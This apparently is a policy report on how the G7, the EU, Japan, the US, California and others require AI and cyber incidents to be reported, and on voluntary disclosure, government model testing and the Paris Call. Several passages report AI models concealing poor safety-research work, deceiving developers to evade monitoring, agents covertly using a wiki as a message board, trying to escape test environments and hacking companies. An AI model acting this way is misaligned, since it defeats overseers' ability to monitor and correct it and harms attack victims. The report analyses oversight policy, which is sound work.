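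| EU, NIS2 | Medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Significant incident | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report a month later | National cyber agency or regulator | Affected EU countries must hear of it; agencies may also tell partners outside the EU |
| EU, GDPR | Any organisation with personal data | Breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Routine inside the EU, with safeguards outside it |
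| US, CIRCIA (rule not yet final) | Infrastructure operators in 16 sectors | Serious attack; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA | CISA can send technical warnings to partners |
| UK, 2018 regulations and 2025 bill | Essential services; the bill adds data centres and IT managers | Incident with a significant impact | 72 hours; under the bill, 24 hours and then 72 | Regulator; under the bill, also the NCSC | The NCSC can warn partners |
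| Canada, Bill C-8 | Designated operators in banking, telecoms, energy and transport | Incident affecting a critical system | At most 72 hours | Communications Security Establishment | The agency has arrangements with foreign partners |

### What AI developers must report

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest reporting duty on developers. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2026.

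A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 translates "undue delay" into specific deadlines. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days if their model has contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, and Meta refused.

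The five-day category appears to cover attacks on other companies as well as theft of the model itself, so it is the most likely to apply to a break-in like those in Japan. The Act also has a separate reporting duty for AI in "high-risk" uses such as recruitment or medical devices, which has little to do with hacking.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sounds similar but covers much less. Developers of frontier models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

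- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

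"Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, from one incident. If an AI agent stole ten million restaurant customers' records, the theft would almost certainly not qualify. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it doesn't cover a model that becomes very good at hacking with less computing power.

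The fourth kind is the most relevant to unintended behaviour because it requires no injury. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research might qualify because it involved concealment, though OpenAI could argue that it did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The statute leaves that judgement largely to the developer, at least at first.

New York's RAISE Act will be faster. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Congress has passed no general law of this kind. The nearest federal equivalent applies only to Anthropic, which promised to tell the US government about malicious activity as part of the deal that ended the June dispute.

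| Duty on developers | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Sharing with foreign governments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Possible with countries that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU |
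| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority for the 24-hour notice | The law lists state bodies and the federal government, but no foreign ones |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the financial regulator | No express route |

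### Do the forms ask about AI?

The official forms for victims seem to have no question about AI. Japan's reporting order lists seven items: the type of report, the operator, an outline of the incident, the computers involved, technical matters, the response, and anything else worth noting. A company that has found an AI tool can mention it under technical matters or in the last item, but no item prompts companies to look for one.

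CISA published a more detailed form on 9 November. According to Mascellino, victims use it to report whether the incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider. They also describe the attacker's actions in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods. Mascellino mentions no question about AI. The ATT&CK terms alone would not show whether AI was involved, because the form would record the same two methods whether an AI agent or a person stole a password and searched a database.

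Nobody knows what share of the Japanese attacks involved AI. If the privacy commission's form had asked whether AI was involved, the 830 reports from early October might have given a rough answer. Three options would work better than a yes-or-no question, which would lead many companies to guess. A company could say that it found an AI tool or the tool's records, that it suspects AI from the pattern of traffic, or that it doesn't know. Most victims would probably choose the last option in their first report, and some could correct it a month later.

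### One attack in Tokyo, Paris and California

In a hypothetical case, a large Japanese airline, its French subsidiary and its California office all use one booking system in the cloud. A criminal opens an account with a Californian AI developer and gets an AI agent to break into the system. The agent copies the records of three million customers, including some from Japan, France and California.

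Suppose the Japanese government has designated the airline, the booking system counts as important, French law applies NIS2's deadlines to the subsidiary, and the developer has signed the EU code. The attack starts at midnight on a Monday. The three-day delay at the cloud provider comes from 渡邉's example.

| Time | Event | Who now knows | Report due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hour 0 | The agent logs in with a contractor's stolen password | The attacker | None |
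| Hour 6 | The agent finishes copying; the cloud provider sees odd traffic | The provider, in part | None |
| Hour 20 | The developer blocks the account for requests that look like hacking | The developer, which can't tell whether the attack worked | None |
| Hour 78 | The cloud provider tells the airline | The airline suspects an intrusion | None |
| Hour 84 | The airline's staff confirm the theft | The airline | The victim's clocks start |
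| Hour 108 | | The French cyber agency | NIS2 early warning |
| Hour 156 | | The French data protection authority too | NIS2 notification and GDPR report |
| Hours 156–204 | | The Japanese transport minister, National Cybersecurity Office and privacy commission | First reports under both Japanese laws |
| Day 12 | Investigators trace the agent to the developer's account | The airline and the developer | The EU code's five days start |
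| Day 17 | | The EU's AI Office | Developer's first report |
| Day 30 | | | None; the first full reports fall due on day 33 |

The French cyber agency hears of the theft on Friday, but the Japanese authorities may not hear until the following Tuesday, even though the airline's head office is in Tokyo. They could learn of it from the French agency before the airline tells them, if the agency passes on the early warning, but its duty to do so under NIS2 applies only within the EU.

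The developer had the most useful fact on the first day. At hour 20 it may even have seen the airline's name in the agent's requests, three days before the airline's staff confirmed the theft. None of the developer laws in the table requires it to call the airline, though a responsible company probably would.

The developer doesn't have to report to California either, because a data theft with no deaths and far less than a billion dollars of property damage isn't a critical safety incident. The airline has to write to its Californian customers by day 33. It would also have to report to CISA by hour 156 if CIRCIA's rule were in force and covered it, but for now that report is voluntary.

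By day 30, therefore, the EU's AI Office is the only authority that must have been told that an AI model was involved. The airline may mention the model in its full report to the Japanese government on day 33. If the criminal had run a downloaded open-weight model instead, there would have been no account to trace and no developer's report, and the AI Office might have heard nothing.

### Speed or accuracy?

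Early reports help other companies more than they help the victim, who has already lost the data. When CISA launched its new form, the agency's Chris Butera said, "One organization's detection is another's protection." AI makes early reporting more urgent, since an agent can move on to the next company within the hour, too soon for any legal deadline to help that company. But the attacks on South Korean banks went on for more than a week, so a report after one day or even three could still have helped the later targets.

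The usual objection to fast reporting is that a company knows very little on the first day and may send officials in the wrong direction. Reporting in stages mostly solves this problem. Under NIS2, companies report suspicions in the early warning, and under Japan's order, operators' first reports need only include the details they already have. The October reports in Japan that gave no number of people affected were still useful as a sign that something was wrong. Mistakes do more damage when they become public, because if a company blames AI in its first announcement and withdraws the claim a month later, the correction will reach far fewer people than the mistake did.

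The US Department of Homeland Security has recommended letting agencies delay a report when filing it could put critical infrastructure at risk, according to SecurityWeek. This might happen if news of an unfixed flaw leaked from the authority that received the report.

In the airline's case, earlier notice from its cloud provider would have sped up reporting about as much as a shorter legal deadline, without a change in the law. Cutting Japan's deadline from three to five days to 24 hours would bring the first report forward by two to four days. If the cloud provider had called after six hours instead of 72, all the airline's reports would have come almost three days sooner. A government that wants faster warnings could therefore do a lot by regulating how quickly IT suppliers tell their customers about incidents. Britain's bill would partly do this by extending the reporting rules to companies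 that manage other firms' systems.

### The cost of reporting the same attack five times

In the first nine days, the airline must file five reports with four sets of authorities: two with the French cyber agency, one with the French data protection authority and one under each Japanese law. The staff who write them are often also trying to get the intruder out. *サイバー攻撃事案報告制度の最前線* (渡邉, 越田 and colleagues, 2025) calls the burden on Japanese victims excessive, because the privacy commission, the ministries and the police may all want a report while the company is still dealing with the attack.

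The problem is at least as bad in the United States. A single incident at an electricity or water company can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies can't check this yet because the text of the final rule is not public, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley.

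Too many reports can also swamp the authority that receives them. American companies warned that CISA's draft definition of an incident would flood the agency with low-impact cases, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. The companies have an interest in narrow rules, but their worry is realistic. Japanese businesses reported 17,139 personal-data breaches in the year to March 2026, or about 47 a day, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* (2026). In early October, the commission received 52 reports a day of unauthorized access alone. The two counts don't cover exactly the same reports, but the commission's workload must have grown greatly within a few weeks.

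Japan is trying to reduce the duplication with common forms. Companies can already use one to report denial-of-service and ransomware attacks. In July the privacy commission proposed another for personal-data breaches caused by other cyberattacks, and wanted to let companies submit reports through the National Cybersecurity Office's platform, according to MLex's *Japan PPC seeks comments on draft revisions to data-breach reporting notification* (2026). The forms reduce repeated paperwork, but 渡邉 warns that each law keeps its own deadline and its own test for which incidents must be reported. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws.

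Companies are more likely to accept the work of reporting if they get useful information in return. Slides from Japan's Cabinet Office describe a council in which the government shares information about attacks with infrastructure operators and their IT suppliers, who must keep it secret. An operator that reports an intrusion and receives a list of the attacker's other servers a day later has a good reason to report the next intrusion early.

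The G7 could agree on a common first report more easily than on a common deadline. Most national deadlines are in laws that parliaments would have to amend, and Congress took years to settle on CIRCIA's 72 hours. But most authorities can change their own forms, so they could agree on half a dozen questions, including how the intruder got in, which technical traces other companies should search for, and whether there is evidence that AI was involved. The airline could then answer them once, on Friday, and attach the same page to all five filings.

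## Can voluntary company reports and shared testing supply the facts?

Voluntary company reports and shared testing can supply some of the facts. In their reports, AI companies explain how they manage risk but rarely mention anything that has gone wrong. Governments' joint tests have improved testing methods but revealed little about the newest models. The chair's statement proposes to build on both, and on work by the OECD and the standards organizations.

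### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 summit in May 2023. That December, the ministers adopted a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct. The principles are for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code is voluntary and lists 11 actions for developers, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and helping to write technical standards.

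The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies were applying the code. The OECD opened a questionnaire in February 2025, after a trial in summer 2024. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 39 questions in seven sections: risk identification, security, public documentation, company governance and incidents, marking of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society.

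A company fills in the form and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company must report again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes the answers in full but "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them. It also tells companies to leave out confidential information. A company therefore can't use the framework to warn others about a new jailbreak or share a list of an attacker's servers.

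Version 2.0 came out on 28 May 2026, the day before the ministers met in Paris. The OECD (2026) simplified the form to attract more small firms. It now has different questions for companies that develop models, companies that build applications and companies that only use AI, and it also covers AI agents. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says the first version relied on free-text answers, while the second adds multiple choice. This will make answers easier to compare, but it will also make it easier for companies to claim procedures they don't have.

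### Who answered

Nineteen organisations had reported by April 2025, and the OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0 on 2 October 2026. Seven organisations in each round were Japanese. The growth came mainly from France, which had no organisations in the first round and nine in the second, when it held the G7 presidency. Many of the newcomers, such as the Paris public transport operator RATP, have little to do with frontier AI. A South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory School, reported in both rounds.

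Most of the large American developers took part, but there are important gaps.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Version 2.0 report by 30 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, though it had pledged one |
| Mistral AI | No | No, though it had pledged one |
| Meta, xAI | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu AI | No | No |

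In May, more than 50 organisations pledged to use the new form, but only about 20 of them had published a report by the end of November. Some of the others may be late, since the OECD accepts reports at any time. Two of the companies without a report, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, were among the seven Japanese companies in the first round.

The attacker who broke into South Korean banks used models from DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI, and none of the three companies has published a report. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which are Chinese, may not be eligible. A participant must be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI or a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China was in none of these groups when the framework began. xAI is eligible because it is based in the United States, an OECD country, as is Meta, which has not published a report either.

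The Hiroshima AI Process has been better at recruiting governments. Its Friends Group grew from 58 members in January 2026 to 70 in August. A separate Partners' Community of companies and international organisations, which supports the group's work, had 52 members in October, according to 春夏冬. The Friends Group's 2026 plan consists of voluntary activities, such as workshops on the reporting framework and studies of how it fits with national rules, according to *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. These could lead more companies to report, but they don't make the reports more informative.

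### What two companies wrote about incidents

In April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic answered the first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. Both answered "yes" when asked whether they used incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to help identify risks. Neither gave details, partly because the form offers only "Yes" or "No" for this question.

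OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives useful information about the company's procedures. It explains that a model rated "High" for a dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before development can continue. It also describes how more than 100 outside specialists from 29 countries tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its launch. Smaller developers could learn from these procedures, and customers could ask their own suppliers whether they do the same.

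In its answers on identifying risk, however, OpenAI did not describe any case in which these procedures had caught or missed a problem. In its account of security, the company mentioned attempts to trick people with targeted emails, and said it had adapted its defences and shared what it learned with other AI developers. It did not say when this happened or whether any attempt succeeded.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is much less detailed. Most answers, including nearly all those about incidents, refer the reader to a section of the company's own website. Those pages may contain plenty of information, but Anthropic can change them later, so the OECD's copy is not a fixed record of what the company said in April 2025. The report's most useful detail is that Anthropic had signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities within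 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Such an agreement can help developers warn each other, but it doesn't give the Italian or Japanese government, for example, a right to receive those warnings.

The framework's questions about incidents are mostly about how companies handle them, with very little about which incidents have occurred. A company could therefore complete it honestly without disclosing any. It would help a great deal to also ask companies how many serious incidents they recorded in the past year, what kind, and whom they told. The OECD may also ask for extra submissions between annual reports, which would let the G7 request an account soon after a serious incident.

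### Do companies disclose only what suits them?

Voluntary reporting has advantages. Governments can start it without waiting for a parliament, and the OECD revised its questionnaire within 16 months. It can also put the same questions to companies in many countries, while each law applies only within certain borders or to certain businesses. A company that doesn't fear a fine may be more willing to admit weaknesses. Bogen and colleagues, who read 24 reports and surveyed 110 people in the AI field, found that writing the reports could push less experienced firms to improve their risk management and get different parts of a large firm to talk to each other.

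The OECD (2025) also read the first reports favourably, finding that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to test and reduce risks. But it relied on the companies' own accounts, which it had not checked. The companies that chose to report were probably more careful than average, so their answers are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical of the reports as a basis for comparing companies. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users. A government could read all 24 reports and still not know which company tests its models most thoroughly. Version 2.0 should reduce this problem by separating the roles of developer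 and user.

University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the participating organisations, and some objected to the researchers' proposal to rank or score the reports. Their objection is reasonable, since a ranking might reward good writing over good practice, but a company with weak safeguards would raise the same objection.

The best evidence of selective disclosure covers a much larger group of companies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none of these risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Misalignment is much closer than discrimination to the "unintended behaviour"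 in the chair's statement.

Saeri and colleagues point out that a company's silence about a risk does not prove that the company ignores it. Some companies may manage the risk privately, and others may write mostly about subjects that investors and lawyers already ask about. The sample also left out several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Still, a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap between 85% and 15%, since these companies build the models. Saeri and colleagues recommend asking every company which risks it faces and which measures address each one. They describe the Hiroshima framework as an initial attempt to standardize such disclosures that still focuses on organisations that develop or deploy AI.

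In early September 2026, after Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Its leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. The company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The wiki's users, who had the most immediate need to know about the incident, had to rely on journalists for that information.

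Two months later, though, OpenAI published unflattering results about its Astra model's work on safety research, including success rates and the failure of its own monitors. No law clearly required so much detail. Companies can be candid without a legal duty, but they choose when and what to disclose. That is acceptable for research that others will study over months, but a government that needs to warn banks or hospitals can't rely on voluntary disclosure.

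Voluntary reports may be more valuable as preparation for mandatory ones. Saeri and colleagues compare them with climate reporting, which began with inconsistent voluntary documents and became more uniform after a common framework appeared in 2017. After Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because emissions can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide and there is no agreed unit for the risk that an AI agent will deceive its operators.

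### A network of government testers

Independent testing can reveal facts that a company has overlooked or would prefer not to publish. The chair's statement therefore also refers to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in late 2025. The new name drops "safety" and emphasizes measurement.

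The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. The network gives the G7 a regular link to South Korea, which was absent from the ministers' discussion of AI security. Its members compare ways of testing models, but they do not pass on warnings about attacks.

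The network has published three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the second test, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and whether models follow safety rules in different languages. In Kiswahili, models sometimes responded to a harmful request with a disclaimer and then gave part of the instructions anyway. A company that tested only in English could easily miss this.

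The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by Britain on cybersecurity. In Singapore's strand, two models acted as agents in nine languages while two others judged their behaviour, and people then checked the results. The judging models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An agent could therefore appear safe in Hindi only because the judging model had misclassified its behaviour. The human checkers could see the models' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

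These findings are useful for deciding how to test models, but much less useful for judging which models are dangerous. In the third exercise, the institutes stated that model results were not their main concern. All three exercises took place before the models of 2026 existed, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise. The British institute's own tests of GPT-6 Astra on its hardest simulated network revealed more about frontier AI than the institutes' joint work has so far.

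The network has meanwhile turned to written guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul in 2026 as they completed their first guide, on automated tests of language models. It covers how to choose a test, set it up, draw out a model's full ability and record the results. The set-up matters because a tester with a small budget may underestimate what a model can do. If two institutes used the same settings, or at least reported them, officials could tell whether different results came from the models or from the tests.

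Members have not settled how much of a test to publish. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold details such as jailbreak techniques and test material on cyberattacks or weapons. This is sensible, because criminals could misuse the material and developers could train a model on the questions. But a government outside the test may then have to trust a result it can't reproduce.

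### Who gets access to the models

Membership in the network does not give a country the ability to test a model. Adan and colleagues examined each member's role in the three exercises and found that the lead institutes ran the models in all three. Australia ran its own tests in the two later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU ran some in the third. The published records do not show Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Canada's work included translating and analysing results in Cantonese and Farsi. Kenya designed new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but the lead institute carried them out.

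The records can't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a bigger role. Dividing the work may be efficient, since ten institutes don't all need to pay for the same computers. But a government that has never run the tests will find it hard to check another country's result in a crisis or to test a risk that matters mainly at home.

An institute can download an open-weight model, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased closed one. OpenAI mentions voluntary agreements from August 2024 with the American and British institutes, but these do not automatically cover the other eight members. A company can also decide how much testers see. With "black-box" access, they can send requests and read the replies but can't examine the model's internal workings. This may be enough to find out whether a model can break into a simulated company, but it is less adequate for finding out whether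 a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test.

American participation matters most because the United States produces most of the leading closed models. The US did not take part in the third exercise, but it hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025. Its testing centre, CAISI (2026), wrote the following February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network while promoting rigorous measurement. Every government defends its interests in such groups, but after the June dispute over Fable 5, allies may reasonably doubt that Washington would always let them test an American model before its release.

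A G7 agreement could improve this situation without a new institution. The members could ask developers to let institutes from at least two countries test each frontier model with the network's methods before release and send the other members a short summary. A company could still refuse, but all seven governments would then know that it had.

### The OECD working party and technical standards

The chair's statement also points to the OECD's working party on AI governance, where government officials prepare common policies and definitions. The OECD published a definition of an AI incident in 2024 and proposed 29 criteria for reporting one in 2025. This work could supply the common definition that the October statement lacks.

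Finally, the statement names the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and the European bodies ETSI, CEN and CENELEC. Their standards can turn a vague promise to "test for cyber risk" into steps that an auditor can check and a customer can write into a contract. But experts from many countries and companies have to agree on each step. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and delays are common. CEN and CENELEC, for example, missed the original April 2025 deadline for standards that the European Commission requested in 2023 to support the AI Act.

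If a standard for testing AI models had been proposed when Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, it would have appeared around the time of the Paris meeting in May 2026. By then, a model had completed a simulated attack on a company network without help. Standards are better suited to things that change slowly, such as how to keep records, protect a model's weights or describe an incident. The G7 could start now with the OECD's criteria for describing incidents, so that Canadian and Italian officials, for example, would at least record an AI agent's misbehavior in the same way.

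## Have governments acted on what was discussed?

By early December 2026, governments had turned some of the October ideas into firmer promises but had put little into practice. The main advance came on 9 November, when nine governments and a group of AI companies signed a declaration in Paris covering incident reporting and early warning. Only four G7 countries signed it. There was no public sign that anyone had set up the high-level group.

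### The Paris call and its signatories

The declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that about 50 people joined by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

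The Prime Minister of Canada listed six governments as endorsing the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Germany, Italy, the United States and the EU are on neither list, but they could still join because the declaration stayed open to new endorsements.

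The United States did not sign, although according to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Germany and Italy did not sign either, but the German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian company Domyn did. The Dutch list also includes Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese company Sakana AI was on the Canadian list but is not on the Dutch one.

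Google and Meta did not sign. Google's absence matters less in Europe, because the company has accepted the EU's code of practice. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI, whose models the South Korean bank attacker used, have promised nothing under the call either.

### What developers promised

In October the ministers only discussed measures that developers "could" take. Under the Paris call, developers commit to disclosing their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also commit to having a way to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. OpenAI's research model gained internet access in September before any customer could use it, so a commitment covering only released products would not have applied.

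The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes downloaded copies. The developers "acknowledge" the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a downloaded model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they don't promise a remedy.

Outside testing is also largely optional. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. A company that already lets outsiders test its models can carry on as before, and one that doesn't can argue that testing wouldn't be appropriate.

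The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the EU's AI Act already provides many of these standards. In a country without such standards, a company has nothing to comply with.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the call for lacking a way to enforce it, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Such a limit would set in advance, for instance, how good at hacking a model may be before its developer has to withhold it. The criticism is fair, since the call also has no penalties, deadlines or inspector. It is useful mostly because named heads of government and chief executives made the promises in public, which makes it easier to embarrass those who break them.

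Verification is a sensitive subject, and governments have published different wording on it. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. Canada's version has the same sentence without that word.

### What governments promised

France influenced the text of the Paris call. The October chair's statement attributed only to the French presidency the view that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are "inherently global". The Paris call contains nearly the same sentence, and nine governments have signed it. The signatories do not mention the October meeting, but they credit the Hiroshima AI Process, the Évian summit, a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI and several other efforts. The call therefore shows that France kept pursuing the same ideas, but not that the other governments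 were acting on a request from the digital ministers.

Some promises go beyond anything 春夏冬 reports from October. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them, though each participant decides what counts as sensitive. This could help Sierra Leone, which does not belong to the international network of government testers, because it could read other countries' results without paying for its own tests.

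Governments also commit to offering confidential channels through which employees can report serious AI risks without fear of retaliation. An engineer may learn of a failed safety test months before any outsider does, so these channels could reveal facts that company reports leave out. Policymakers recognize that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country, but they don't propose a rule for deciding this.

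### Incident sharing became firmer

The October statement described a coordinated approach to risks and incidents as necessary. In the Paris call, an international text from less than three weeks after the October meeting, policymakers, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and call rapid alert systems "essential". 春夏冬's account of the October meeting includes no call for rapid warnings.

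The details are weaker than the heading suggests. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They name cyber incidents, "AI control" incidents and early signs of serious harm. An agent that tries to escape its test environment and fails could count as such a sign. Including near misses is sensible because developers can learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

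The call doesn't specify who should receive an alert, how soon, or what it should contain. It describes sharing between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies, but not with the victims of an attack. So developers still haven't promised to warn a company when they see a customer's agent attacking it.

By early December there was no public sign that the signatories had a working alert system. Four weeks is a short time to build one, so this is not yet evidence of failure. A list of contact officials and an agreed one-page form by the spring would be reasonable signs of progress.

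### The foreign ministers' declaration

The G7 foreign ministers also met in Paris, on 9 and 10 November. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026) has more formal weight within the G7 than the October statement because all seven ministers and the EU's foreign policy chief issued it together. They include the ministers of Germany, Italy and the United States, which are missing from the Paris call.

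Frontier AI is one of 17 subjects in the declaration, along with Ukraine, Iran, food security and undersea cables. According to 日本時事新聞, the ministers recognized the scientific and economic opportunities of frontier models but warned that hostile states and other malicious actors could use them for cyberattacks and crime, or to acquire or improve weapons. They promised to continue discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels. Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026) adds that they stressed stronger security in AI governance.

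The declaration is stronger on misuse than the October text. The foreign ministers named states as possible culprits and added nuclear weapons and explosives to the earlier list of chemical, biological and radiological dangers. But neither account of the declaration mentions loss of control or sharing information about AI incidents. One possible reason is that foreign ministers deal mainly with hostile governments and armed groups, so misuse is closest to their work. Another is that all seven members had to agree on each phrase, whereas France could write the October statement itself. The published texts don't show which reason mattered more.

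The same declaration shows that the G7 can be more specific when its members want to be. The ministers encouraged countries to share information about accidents involving satellite systems and to cooperate in recovery exercises. The G7 also launched a network of ports with Brazil and South Korea to combat drug smuggling. A similar arrangement for AI attacks could also have included South Korea, but the ministers promised only more talks on AI.

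### No sign of the high-level group

The high-level group has made the least visible progress of the ideas discussed in October. The Paris call does not mention it, and neither does 日本時事新聞's account of the foreign ministers' declaration. The closest passage is the signatories' promise to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

That is vaguer than the October option, in which G7 members had at least considered a specific kind of body for a specific job. The signatories in Paris were still asking whether they needed any mechanism at all. A mechanism they created could be broader, since it might include companies and countries outside the G7, but it could not easily coordinate the G7's own tracks while three G7 members had not signed.

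The call also leaves out the larger AI safety organization that Canada had discussed with its G7 partners, as Karadeglija reported, though it cites the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

France's presidency ends on 31 December, and after that the United States will set the agenda. If nobody creates the group before then, its future will depend largely on the US government, which did not sign the Paris call. The US might still want a small group of senior officials, because it prefers to share sensitive facts with a few allies. The finance track's plans for exercises on AI attacks don't depend on the group.

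Smaller talks between governments have continued. Japan and France met in Tokyo on 5 November for their first round of talks in about 23 months, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催* (2026). The meeting suggests that both governments are interested, but it is weaker evidence of results.

### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported on the day of the Paris call that Britain hoped to bring international AI standards to the G20 during its 2027 presidency. The plan had been given a name three weeks later.

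On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction.

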